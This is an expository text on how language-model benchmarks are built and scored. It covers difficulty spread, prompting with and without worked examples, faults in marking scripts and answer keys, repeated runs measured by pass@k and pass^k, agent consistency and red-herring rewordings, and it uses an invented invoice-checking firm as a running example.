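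If the easy items in the example are at 0 on the difficulty scale and the hard ones are at 1, turning the 90/10 mix into the 50/50 mix means moving 40% of the items a distance of 1, so the mismatch is 0.40. B's lead over A goes from −5 points on easy items to 20 points on hard ones, a change of 25. Sun and colleagues prove that a mismatch can shift the comparison between two models by at most its size times the steepest rate at which the lead changes along the scale. If the lead changes steadily, that limit is 0.40 × 25, or 10 points, which equals the actual shift from A leading by 2.5 to B leading by 7.5.

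If testers don't know what mix of difficulty levels users will face, Sun and colleagues recommend spreading tasks evenly across the levels. Suppose one model is better than another by some average amount over the whole scale, but nobody knows at which levels. Only an even spread is sure to show the full average lead, because any other mix could put too little weight on the levels where the better model is ahead.

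Even spacing is a sensible default, but what counts as even depends on the scale. Invoices of 5, 24, 43, 61 and 80 lines grow by about the same number of lines at each step, while invoices of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 lines double at each step. The proof doesn't determine which scale to use.

Sun and colleagues used the one-parameter formula to estimate the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks, then measured how far each benchmark was from an even spread of difficulties. The mismatch was at least 0.10 in ten of them. It was 0.164 for MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and highest, at 0.178, for a school science test with 4,241 questions, so a large benchmark can also be uneven. The mismatch is harmless if the benchmark's mix of difficulties happens to be the one a user cares about, but few users will have checked whether it is.

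They also looked for gaps, which are stretches of the scale without any items. Eight of the benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that developers often use to track a model's progress in training, had a gap covering 18% of the scale, and its five widest gaps together covered half.

A gap between tested levels of difficulty can hide real progress. Suppose the firm tests only invoices of 5 and 80 lines, and an update raises the chatbot's success rate on 20-line invoices from 60% to 95%. If the chatbot gets the 5-line invoices right and the 80-line ones wrong both before and after the update, its score won't change. Repeating the same items won't reveal the improvement. Sun and colleagues prove that when an improvement is confined to a range of difficulty no wider than the widest gap, no number of repetitions guarantees a better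 chance of detecting it than of raising a false alarm.

Evaluators can fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty by writing new items. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items to be slightly easier or harder, estimated the difficulty of each new version by running their models on it, and kept the one nearest the middle of the gap after a human expert had reviewed it. In eight benchmarks, adding three items shrank the combined width of the three largest gaps by an average of 33%, compared with the 35% that three perfectly placed items would have achieved.

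### Levels for the invoice test

The invented firm grades its invoices by lines and sets five levels: 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Each level doubles the one before, so five levels cover the whole domain. Steps of equal size would waste items at the top, because going from 70 lines to 75 is likely to matter much less than going from 5 to 10. It counts each invoice from the past year towards the nearest level:

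| Lines | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the firm's invoices | 45% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A random sample of 100 invoices would contain only about five of the longest, too few to reliably estimate the chatbot's success rate on them. The firm therefore draws the same number at random from each level, then multiplies each level's success rate by that level's share of the firm's invoices and adds the results. This weighted average estimates how the chatbot would do on the firm's actual invoices. If the rates were 100%, 100%, 98%, 90% and 60%, the plain average would be 89.6% and the weighted average 96.7%. This is below the 98% the firm requires, but the separate rates show that the firm might reach it by giving invoices of 40 lines or more to an employee.

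Discounts and a second tax rate can also make an invoice hard, and they may be more common on long invoices. A fall in the success rate at 40 lines could then come from the length or from these extras. The firm labels each invoice by whether it has either extra, draws both kinds at every level, and weights each combination by how common it is. It also has a clerk check the selected invoices for features that people hardly notice, such as credit notes and lines with a quantity of zero, and record which invoices contain them.

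## Prompting with or without examples, and marking the answers

The invented firm now has invoices at five levels of length. It must decide what to write above each invoice and how to recognise a correct total in the reply before it can count right answers. Either decision can change a score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

### What worked examples add

A zero-shot test measures whether a model can do a task from an instruction alone, while a few-shot test measures whether it can learn the task from worked examples in the prompt. If a model succeeds only with examples, it may have learned the task from them or only the format of the answer.

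In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested it with an instruction alone, with an instruction and one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, its score rose from 81.5 to 84.0 and then 85.0 out of 100. An example trivia question seldom contains the answer to a new one, so much of the TriviaQA gain from the first example probably came from showing GPT-3 what kind of answer to give.

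Brown and colleagues thought a zero-shot test could be "unfairly hard". For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200 metres may not know which columns to include. But they also thought tests with one example or none were the fairest comparison with people, who often start a task with no more than that.

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that a model would reason in steps without any examples if the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Until then, testers had usually supplied worked examples. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the phrase still raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, from 67.3% to 81.4% on the GSM8K word problems. The score of Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, rose only from 83.8% to 86.1%, because Mathstral usually writes out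 its steps anyway.

### A marking script that read the wrong number

By 2025 some researchers doubted that worked examples still helped with mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA3 and Gemma2 families, along with Ministral-8B and two older models. The models ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It used the full test sets of GSM8K, with 1,319 problems, and MATH, with 5,000 harder competition problems. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

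The usual marking script for GSM8K ignored the box and took the last number in the reply. If a model answers the museum question by putting the correct answer, 47, in the box and then adds "for 3 adults and 5 children", the script takes 5 and marks the answer wrong. Worked examples hide this fault because they end with "So the answer is" and a number, and the model copies that ending. When Cheng and colleagues made the script read the box, the zero-shot scores on GSM8K rose above all the few-shot ones.

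That comparison was uneven, because they had corrected the marking only for the zero-shot answers. They then applied the corrected marking to every condition and tried several methods of choosing eight examples. In most cases the examples left accuracy about the same or lowered it, but they clearly helped LLaMA3.2-1B, a very small model, and the older LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. The corrected marking had already removed any advantage from the format, so these models seem to have needed the examples to learn how to set out a solution.

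A model can also get similar scores with and without examples while failing on different problems. LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. Adding the examples changed the outcome on about one in seven GSM8K problems.

Pushkin and colleagues found an even larger marking effect. The solutions supplied with GSM8K end with four hash signs and the answer, and one of the researchers' scripts looked for that pattern. The script gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 3.0% with one example in the prompt and 81.1% with sixteen. The extra examples had mostly taught the model to type the hash signs rather than to do mathematics. When the researchers prompted it to state its final answer as a single number, it scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen.

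Whether to mark a correct but badly formatted answer wrong depends on the claim being tested. A total that a program can't find is a failure if the program has to enter the chatbot's totals in the accounts, but not if an employee will read them.

### Where examples still help

Results on sorting text into categories look quite different. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared zero-shot prompts with four-example prompts on five tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Both models were tested with direct answers and with a chain of thought. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

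| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, with steps | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | +0.8 | +1.7 | +7.5 | +0.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | +0.6 | +1.0 | −3.0 | +8.1 |
| Positive or negative film review | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Irony in tweets | +1.4 | +3.6 | +12.6 | +11.7 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | +1.1 | +3.1 | +11.9 | +13.6 |

Some of these gains are tiny. GPT-5.2's gain of 0.6 points is three questions out of 500. Still, all ten of its changes are positive, and Qwen3-8B gained a good deal on irony and sarcasm.

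The difference from mathematics probably comes from what the instruction leaves out. A word problem has the same answer whoever sets it, but whether a tweet counts as sarcastic depends partly on how the people who labelled the data defined sarcasm. The zero-shot prompt named the possible labels without defining them. Qwen3-8B's direct answers on sarcasm were right 32% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Four examples raised this to 44%. This pattern fits the advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends zero-shot prompts for familiar tasks with a clear output format and says to expect failures on new formats, specialist labels and ambiguous tasks.

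Adding more examples doesn't help steadily, either. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with between zero and eight examples. They scored the results by F1, which falls when a model misses articles on a topic or assigns too many to it, and which is 1 for perfect sorting. The best number of examples was zero for two models, two for another two and eight for the fifth. Two Meta models show how much this can matter in a comparison:

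| Examples in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The larger model does much better than the smaller one when given no examples, but much worse when given two. A report that gave only one row would leave readers confident, and possibly wrong, about which model sorts news better.

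Dwivedi and Soni also had to correct their marking before they could trust the larger model's scores. Their first script searched each reply for the exact category names, so it rejected "Sci/Tech" when the category was "Science/Technology". The dip at two examples remained after the correction.

### Examples and reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to gain the least from worked examples, and some do worse with them. Wang, Liang and colleagues (*From Harm to Help*, 2025) gave five open reasoning models similar problems before each test question, with full solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. On the 2025 AIME competition, one such example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA's science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by only 4% to 8%.

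One of their cases shows how a good example can mislead a model. The worked problem ruled out adjacent pairs. The test question was about choosing chairs from a row so that no chosen chair had a chosen chair on both sides, which rules out three consecutive chairs but allows pairs. The model ruled out pairs too, as in the worked problem. A person might make the same mistake after a page of very similar exercises.

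The models in that experiment had at most 32 billion parameters. Results for stronger models are less dramatic. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 had to predict which of two research ideas would turn out better, at three settings of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.7% | 57.9% |
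| Medium | 59.6% | 59.0% |
| High | 61.1% | 60.4% |

Without examples, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, while adding examples never changed it by more than 0.7 points. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in scenarios with altered rules, a version of DeepSeek-R1 answered everything correctly without examples. With examples, it scored between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules.

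Worked examples usually change a strong model's results only slightly, for better or worse. GPT-5.2 gained slightly on sorting text, where examples show how people apply the labels, and GPT-5 gained almost nothing on predicting research results. Both models date from 2025, so a tester with a newer model should try prompts with and without examples.

### Wording, effort and budget

Accuracy also depends on the rest of the prompt. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that giving the model an expert role raised accuracy by 12% to 44% across 20 models and seven benchmarks, with the largest gains in arithmetic. Such large gains suggest that the models could do much more than the plain prompts showed. But the role may also have changed the format of the answers, in which case the marking faults described above could account for part of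 the gain.

The style of the examples also affects accuracy. Pushkin and colleagues gave Mathstral one solved problem at a time. It got 72.2% right when the solutions came from the GSM8K dataset and 81.6% when it had written them itself. *LittleLearner* (2026) gave a small model the same example questions with solutions in several styles. Solutions in full sentences improved on the zero-shot result, and all the other styles made it worse.

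A chat service may also change the conditions without telling the user. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that an answer from GPT-5 may depend on hidden choices about which model and how much effort to use. Two employees who paste in the same invoice could therefore be testing different systems. A tester should fix the model and the effort where the service allows it, and otherwise record that the service chose them.

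Using more computation does not always improve accuracy more. Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's direct answers with two methods that use more tokens. Sampling several chains of thought and taking a majority vote used 13 times as many tokens as direct answers and raised the average F1 score only from 0.873 to 0.877. A single longer chain of thought used less than four times as many tokens as direct answers and reached 0.89.

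Limits on reply length can produce false failures. Guo and colleagues allowed 512 tokens for ordinary answers and up to 2,048 for long reasoning. Suppose the invented firm set a limit of 512 and the chatbot needed 20 tokens of working per invoice line. It would finish a 20-line invoice in 400 tokens but run out of space on every invoice of 40 or 80 lines. The success rate would fall sharply between 20 and 40 lines, making it look as though the chatbot couldn't add long columns.

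A chatbot with a calculator can still misread a quantity or leave out a discount, but its failures will no longer be good evidence of how well it does arithmetic.

### How hard to try before calling it a failure

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. A failure under one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the prompt, tools or settings could have caused the failure.

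*Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether three models could recognise phrases such as "take a walk", in which the verb adds little meaning. With an instruction alone, models that failed typically answered "no" to everything, which looks like complete inability. When the prompt also included positive and negative examples, two of the models got about 85% right. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, reached only 67% because it now answered "yes" too often. This is better evidence of a real weakness than the all-"no" answers, since the same prompt worked for the other two models.

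The right amount of elicitation depends on the claim. Someone who wants to show that a model can't help with a dangerous task should try many prompts and generous settings, because other people will try them too. An accounts office that uses a model only needs to know what its employees will get from the prompt they use.

Trying many prompts and reporting the best score tends to overstate the success rate. Suppose ten prompts all have a true success rate of 80%, and a tester runs each on the same 100 items. The scores will vary by about four points either way by chance. If they vary independently, the best of the ten will average about 86%, six points above the true rate. Running the chosen prompt on new items removes this bias.

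Perez, Kiela and Cho made a related criticism of early few-shot research in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). Researchers reported how well models did with a handful of examples, but had chosen their prompts by testing them on many more, which someone with only a handful couldn't have done. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the few examples, the results were barely better than with a prompt picked at random. They concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models could do with so little data.

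The same question arises when researchers tune only one side of a comparison. *TransMode-LLM* (2026), a study of predicting how people travel, picked the best number of examples from one to ten for each model and compared that result with the zero-shot one. Unless the researchers picked the number on separate items, chance could favor the few-shot result, because it was the best of up to ten tries while the zero-shot result came from a single try.

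### When the answer key is wrong

A perfect prompt and script will still give the wrong score if the answer key has mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such mistakes in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. They used the four-parameter version of item response theory, which dates from 1981 and adds a floor *c*, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling *d* to the two-parameter formula:

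$$P(\text{agrees with the key}) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Stronger models should agree with the key more often than weaker ones if it is right, and less often if it is wrong. When the key is right, the ceiling should be close to 1. For an item with two options, a floor of 0.5, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the chance of agreement with a ceiling of 1 rises from 56% for a model of ability −2 to 94% for one of ability 2. With a ceiling of 0, it falls from 44% to 6%. Land and Bikel fitted each item both ways and flagged it if the falling curve matched the answers better.

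The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, using judgements from several strong models, classified 81% of them as mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding matters of opinion, 95% had a wrong answer key. These figures aren't fully independent evidence, because strong models were used both to flag the items and to judge them. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but the remaining strong models may make the same mistakes.

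The share of flagged items varied widely. It was under 1% in multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, 4% in GPQA's hardest set, and 32% in the hard chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark that asks which of two replies is better. Land and Bikel found three common causes:

- A mechanical rule chose the answer. One key preferred a reply claiming that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.
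- The authors copied a mistake from an older benchmark.
- The item had no single best answer. In one geometry problem both replies correctly gave 37 degrees and differed mainly in layout.

A flag is only a reason to recheck the item. On a hard question, weak models may guess at random while strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong option, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong answer key. The method also needs many models. With only seven, the share of real errors among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 71%.

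Wrong answer keys can help expose contamination, since a model is unlikely to reach them by reasoning. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

For some tasks, a computer can produce the answer key. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, asked models which functions in a program call which others, and got the correct answers by running 10,583 programs and recording the calls. While building their tools, they found errors in an older benchmark with a handmade key. Answer format was still a problem with their method, and some errors by Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, came from giving a class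 name where the format required something else.

### Fixing the prompt for the invoice test

A workable rule is to choose the simplest prompt that contains everything a competent person would need, finalize it using items outside the test, and then keep it unchanged. The firm in the invented example applies the rule as follows.

1. It sets aside 25 invoices, five at each level of length, which will never count towards the result.
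2. It writes an instruction that states the rounding rule and the order of discount and tax, and asks for a last line consisting of the word TOTAL and the amount. A new clerk should be able to follow it.
3. It fixes the model version, the reasoning effort and the absence of tools, and sets a reply limit long enough for 80 lines of working.
4. It tries three prompts on the 25 invoices, with these invented results:

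| Prompt | Right out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Instruction, total only | 17 |
| Instruction, with working for each line | 23 |
| The same, with two worked invoices added | 24 |

5. It chooses the second prompt. One extra invoice out of 25 could easily be luck, and the worked invoices would make every prompt longer and could mislead the chatbot on an unusual bill. If the instruction had left the chatbot guessing about a house rule, the firm would first have tried stating the rule more clearly.
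6. It has an employee read all 75 replies and compare them with the script's marks. The script should treat 1,234.50 and 1.234,50 as the same amount, and should pass any reply without a TOTAL line to a person.
7. It builds the answer key by calculating each total in a spreadsheet and comparing it with the amount on the invoice that went out. A bookkeeper settles any disagreement.

The answer key needs care because the firm requires a 98% success rate. If 2% of the totals in the key were wrong, a chatbot that was right 99% of the time would score about 97% and fail.

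Once the test begins, the firm saves every reply. If it finds a fault in the script, it can fix the script and mark all the saved replies again. If it finds a fault in the prompt, it needs a new prompt and new invoices, because it has already seen how the chatbot does on the old ones. The firm checks the key for the answers marked wrong and for a random sample of those marked right, because checking only the wrong ones would miss any mistake in the key that had wrongly given the chatbot a point.

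## Repeating and rewording the same question

The invented firm has fixed its prompt and checked its answer key. It now has to repeat some invoices and reword others to find out whether the chatbot would give the same total a second time, and whether a trivial change to an invoice would make it fail. Running each invoice once and counting the correct totals wouldn't show either.

### Right at least once, or right every time

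Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. A tester estimates them by running the item *n* times and counting the successes, *c*:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

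Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. Suppose the chatbot totals one invoice six times and gets it right five times. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them include only correct runs, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. All 15 include at least one correct run, so pass@4 is 100%.

Counting groups gives the right figure on average, as long as there are at least k runs. Raising the observed rate to the fourth power, which here gives 48%, gives too high a figure on average. For example, if an item's true success rate is 50%, the chance of four successes in a row is about 6%, but this shortcut applied to six runs gives 13% on average.

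The score for a whole test is the average over its items. Two invented models could both average 90% over repeated runs of a 100-item test. Model A gets each item right 90% of the time, while Model B always gets 90 of the items right and never gets the other 10.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Models A and B would both score about 90% on a single run of the test. Asking again nearly always helps with model A but never with model B.

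Pass@k suits work in which a wrong attempt does little harm and a reliable check can pick out the right one, such as programming with automatic tests. Pass^k suits a task that a model will repeat many times with nobody checking, such as answering the same question about refunds. An accounts office totals each invoice once, so it can use pass@1 to estimate how many totals will be wrong. It can use the other two measures to judge whether asking again would catch those errors.

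Pass^k is the chance of getting the same item right on all k attempts, not the chance of getting k different items right. If someone picks four different items at random, model A gets all four right 66% of the time and model B 65%, even though model B's pass^4 is 90%.

### Easy questions in families of four

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on questions that most people find easy. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, has 544 prompts, 58% of which include an image. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

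The prompts come in 136 families of four, which the researchers built as follows.

1. They collected failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new "seed" questions that each tested a single skill. They ran each seed four times on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. A seed also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense, and absurd for a leading model to fail. This left 321 seeds.
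2. They wrote four variants of each seed by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. For six seeds they couldn't find four such variants, which left 315 families.
3. Four people tried each seed with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed.
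4. An audit removed another 115 families, mostly for ambiguous questions, faulty answers or variants that changed the task. The researchers then dropped one variant from each remaining family.

Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools or worked examples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. Kelly and colleagues calculated scores for each prompt and for each family of four prompts. Family pass^4 is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each prompt in the family four times. They estimated it by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 values. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right, and it was at least 98.5% for every model.

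| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
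| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%. Much of that drop is expected, because family pass^4 requires 16 successes. If GPT-6.2 Astra had failed independently 2.2% of the time on every prompt, it would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time. It reached 92.4% because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts. Its pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so it resembles model B and nearly always fails about 2% of prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's pass@4 and pass^4 differ by 31 points, so its answers to the same prompt often changed between right and wrong.

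For the stronger models, changing the wording exposed more failures than repeating the prompt did. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six runs. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers in 324. That version had passed the audit but was evidently much harder for models than the others. A tester who had written only one version would have either concluded that models lack the skill or seen hardly any problem, depending on the version.

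A measure that requires every answer to be right also magnifies the effect of rare events. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, and counting those refusals as right would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. The invented firm was therefore right to leave scanned invoices out of its claim.

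### Questions kept because a model had failed them

The failure rates in Humanity's First Exam don't apply to easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in their panel had failed it. This excludes easy questions that all of those models got right every time, so the rates probably overstate how often models fail easy questions overall.

The researchers acknowledge this limit and add that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished writing the questions. Comparisons among those 16 are fairer because none of them were on the panels whose failures decided which questions stayed. The separation is incomplete, however, because the researchers also used answers from some of the tested models in the audit and in choosing which variants to drop. The later release dates also don't make the questions typical, because new models often share the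 weaknesses of older ones.

The selection also exaggerates some signs of progress. GPT-5.5's family pass^4 was 51.7%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-5.5 was on the panel, so its own mistakes helped decide which questions stayed. The rise from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is better evidence that models are becoming more reliable, because neither model was on the panel.

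The results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. People got 90.8% of the final seed questions right, and their mistakes were mostly slips such as leaving out a letter. Twelve of the models had a pass@1 above 90.8% across the whole benchmark. Each person tried a seed once and never saw its variants, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

### Agents that take a different route each time

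An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. At each step, it may act differently from the last time it tried the task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

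They ran each task five times in its original wording. They also ran it with five paraphrases of the instructions, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with data in altered formats. To measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, they took its success rate *p* on each task and averaged (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. The score is 1 if, on each task, the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. Models A and B above, which both average 90%, would score 0.64 and 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Five runs are also rather few, since a task with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

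Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers combined consistency, robustness to changes, and how well agents predicted their own success into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Most agents handled broken tools well, but paraphrased instructions, which should have been easier, lowered some models' accuracy.

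The paraphrase measure probably misses some of the failures that rewording causes. It divides an agent's accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by its accuracy on the originals and caps the ratio at 1. An agent that solved 80 of 100 tasks in the original wording and a partly different 80 in the new wording would get a perfect score. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one set of tools for each, and its newest models predate the improvement between the two Claude Fable versions.

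*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether differences between runs can indicate that an answer is wrong. Agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and the agents could search, open a document or give a final answer. When an agent took only one or two different sequences of actions over its ten runs, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it took four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

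A user can use this by running a question three times and accepting the answer only if all three runs agree. For three of the models, this raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88%, but left about 40% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by two points at most, because an agent that started with a wrong approach in one run tended to do so in all of them.

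Agreement was a poor guide to correctness on the hardest questions. Mehta classed 36 questions as hard because the models' average success rate on them was below 40%. In 61 cases, a model took a consistent route on one of these questions, and in 52 of those the marking script rejected its usual answer. About 30% of those 52 rejections were marking faults, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves roughly 36 wrong answers out of 61.

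A high failure rate is unsurprising because a question counted as hard only if models usually got it wrong. Under more lenient marking, consistent cases still did 9 to 16 points better than inconsistent ones, so agreement is still weak evidence of a right answer on hard questions. "Consistent" here also describes the agent's actions, and two runs can take the same actions but end with different answers.

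Repeats can also reveal how uneven a model's ability is. Mehta cites τ-bench's original 2024 results, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of single attempts and had a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) of 25%. If it had succeeded 60% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been under 2%, so it must have done some tasks very reliably and others much less reliably.

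### New numbers, new names and irrelevant details

A model that has memorised an answer, or that always makes the same mistake, gives the same answer however often a tester repeats the question. Changing the question can expose both. The museum question from the beginning, to which the answer was 47 euros, could change in these ways:

| Change | Example | Right answer | Why accuracy might fall |
|---|---|---|---|
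| New setting | A zoo replaces the museum | 47 euros | The model relied on familiar wording |
| New numbers | 4 adults at 8 euros and 6 children at 3 euros | 50 euros | It recalled the old answer, or the new sum is harder |
| Irrelevant detail | "The museum has 12 rooms" | 47 euros | It tries to use every number it sees |
| New item | A pool charges 6 euros a swim or 50 euros for ten. How much do ten swims save? | 10 euros | It had seen the old item, or the new one is harder |

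Only rewordings that change the right answer can show whether a model has memorised that answer. A model that had just learned to reply "47 euros" would still be right on the versions about the zoo and the museum with 12 rooms.

The best-known study of such changes is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues rewrote GSM8K word problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports that adding a single irrelevant clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%. The models tested are long out of date, and the problems were at grade-school level. Akimitsu ran a newer and harder version of the experiment.

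### Red herrings in an economics exam

The exam has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Akimitsu wrote a second version of every problem, adding a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The red herring was typically 37 words long, in a problem of about 226 words, and didn't change the right answer. Each version came with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." Thirty-eight models answered all four variants of every problem five times, which produced 45,402 usable answers.

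Models got 58.7% of the original problems right. The red herring lowered their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with it, the worst-affected by 27.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved by a negligible 0.2 points.

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the accuracy lost to the red herring. Models that reason at length by default lost 11.4 points, against 13.9 for models with no such mode, a difference small enough to be chance. This is rather surprising, because working through a problem in steps would seem to make it easier to ignore a passage that no step requires.

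The affected answers gave little sign that anything was wrong. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the share of answers with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. Yet the models explained themselves about as often as before, their final answers followed from their stated reasoning nearly as often, and they repeated the same answer across the five runs about as consistently. An office that relied on agreement between runs would have missed many of these mistakes.

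A separate judge model marked most of the answers, but lenient or mistaken marking doesn't seem to explain the result. The red herring still lowered scores by 21 points on the answers that a fixed rule could mark. It is less clear how far the loss is peculiar to language models. Akimitsu didn't test students, and many students would probably also try to use a plausible but irrelevant paragraph in an exam question. That comparison matters less to an office deciding whether to trust a model, since real documents are full of irrelevant passages.

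### Has the model seen the question before?

A tester can check for contamination by comparing a model's results on published items, which may have been in its training data, with its results on versions that have new numbers and therefore new answers. The model should do about equally well on both if it calculates the answers, and worse on the new versions if it recalls them.

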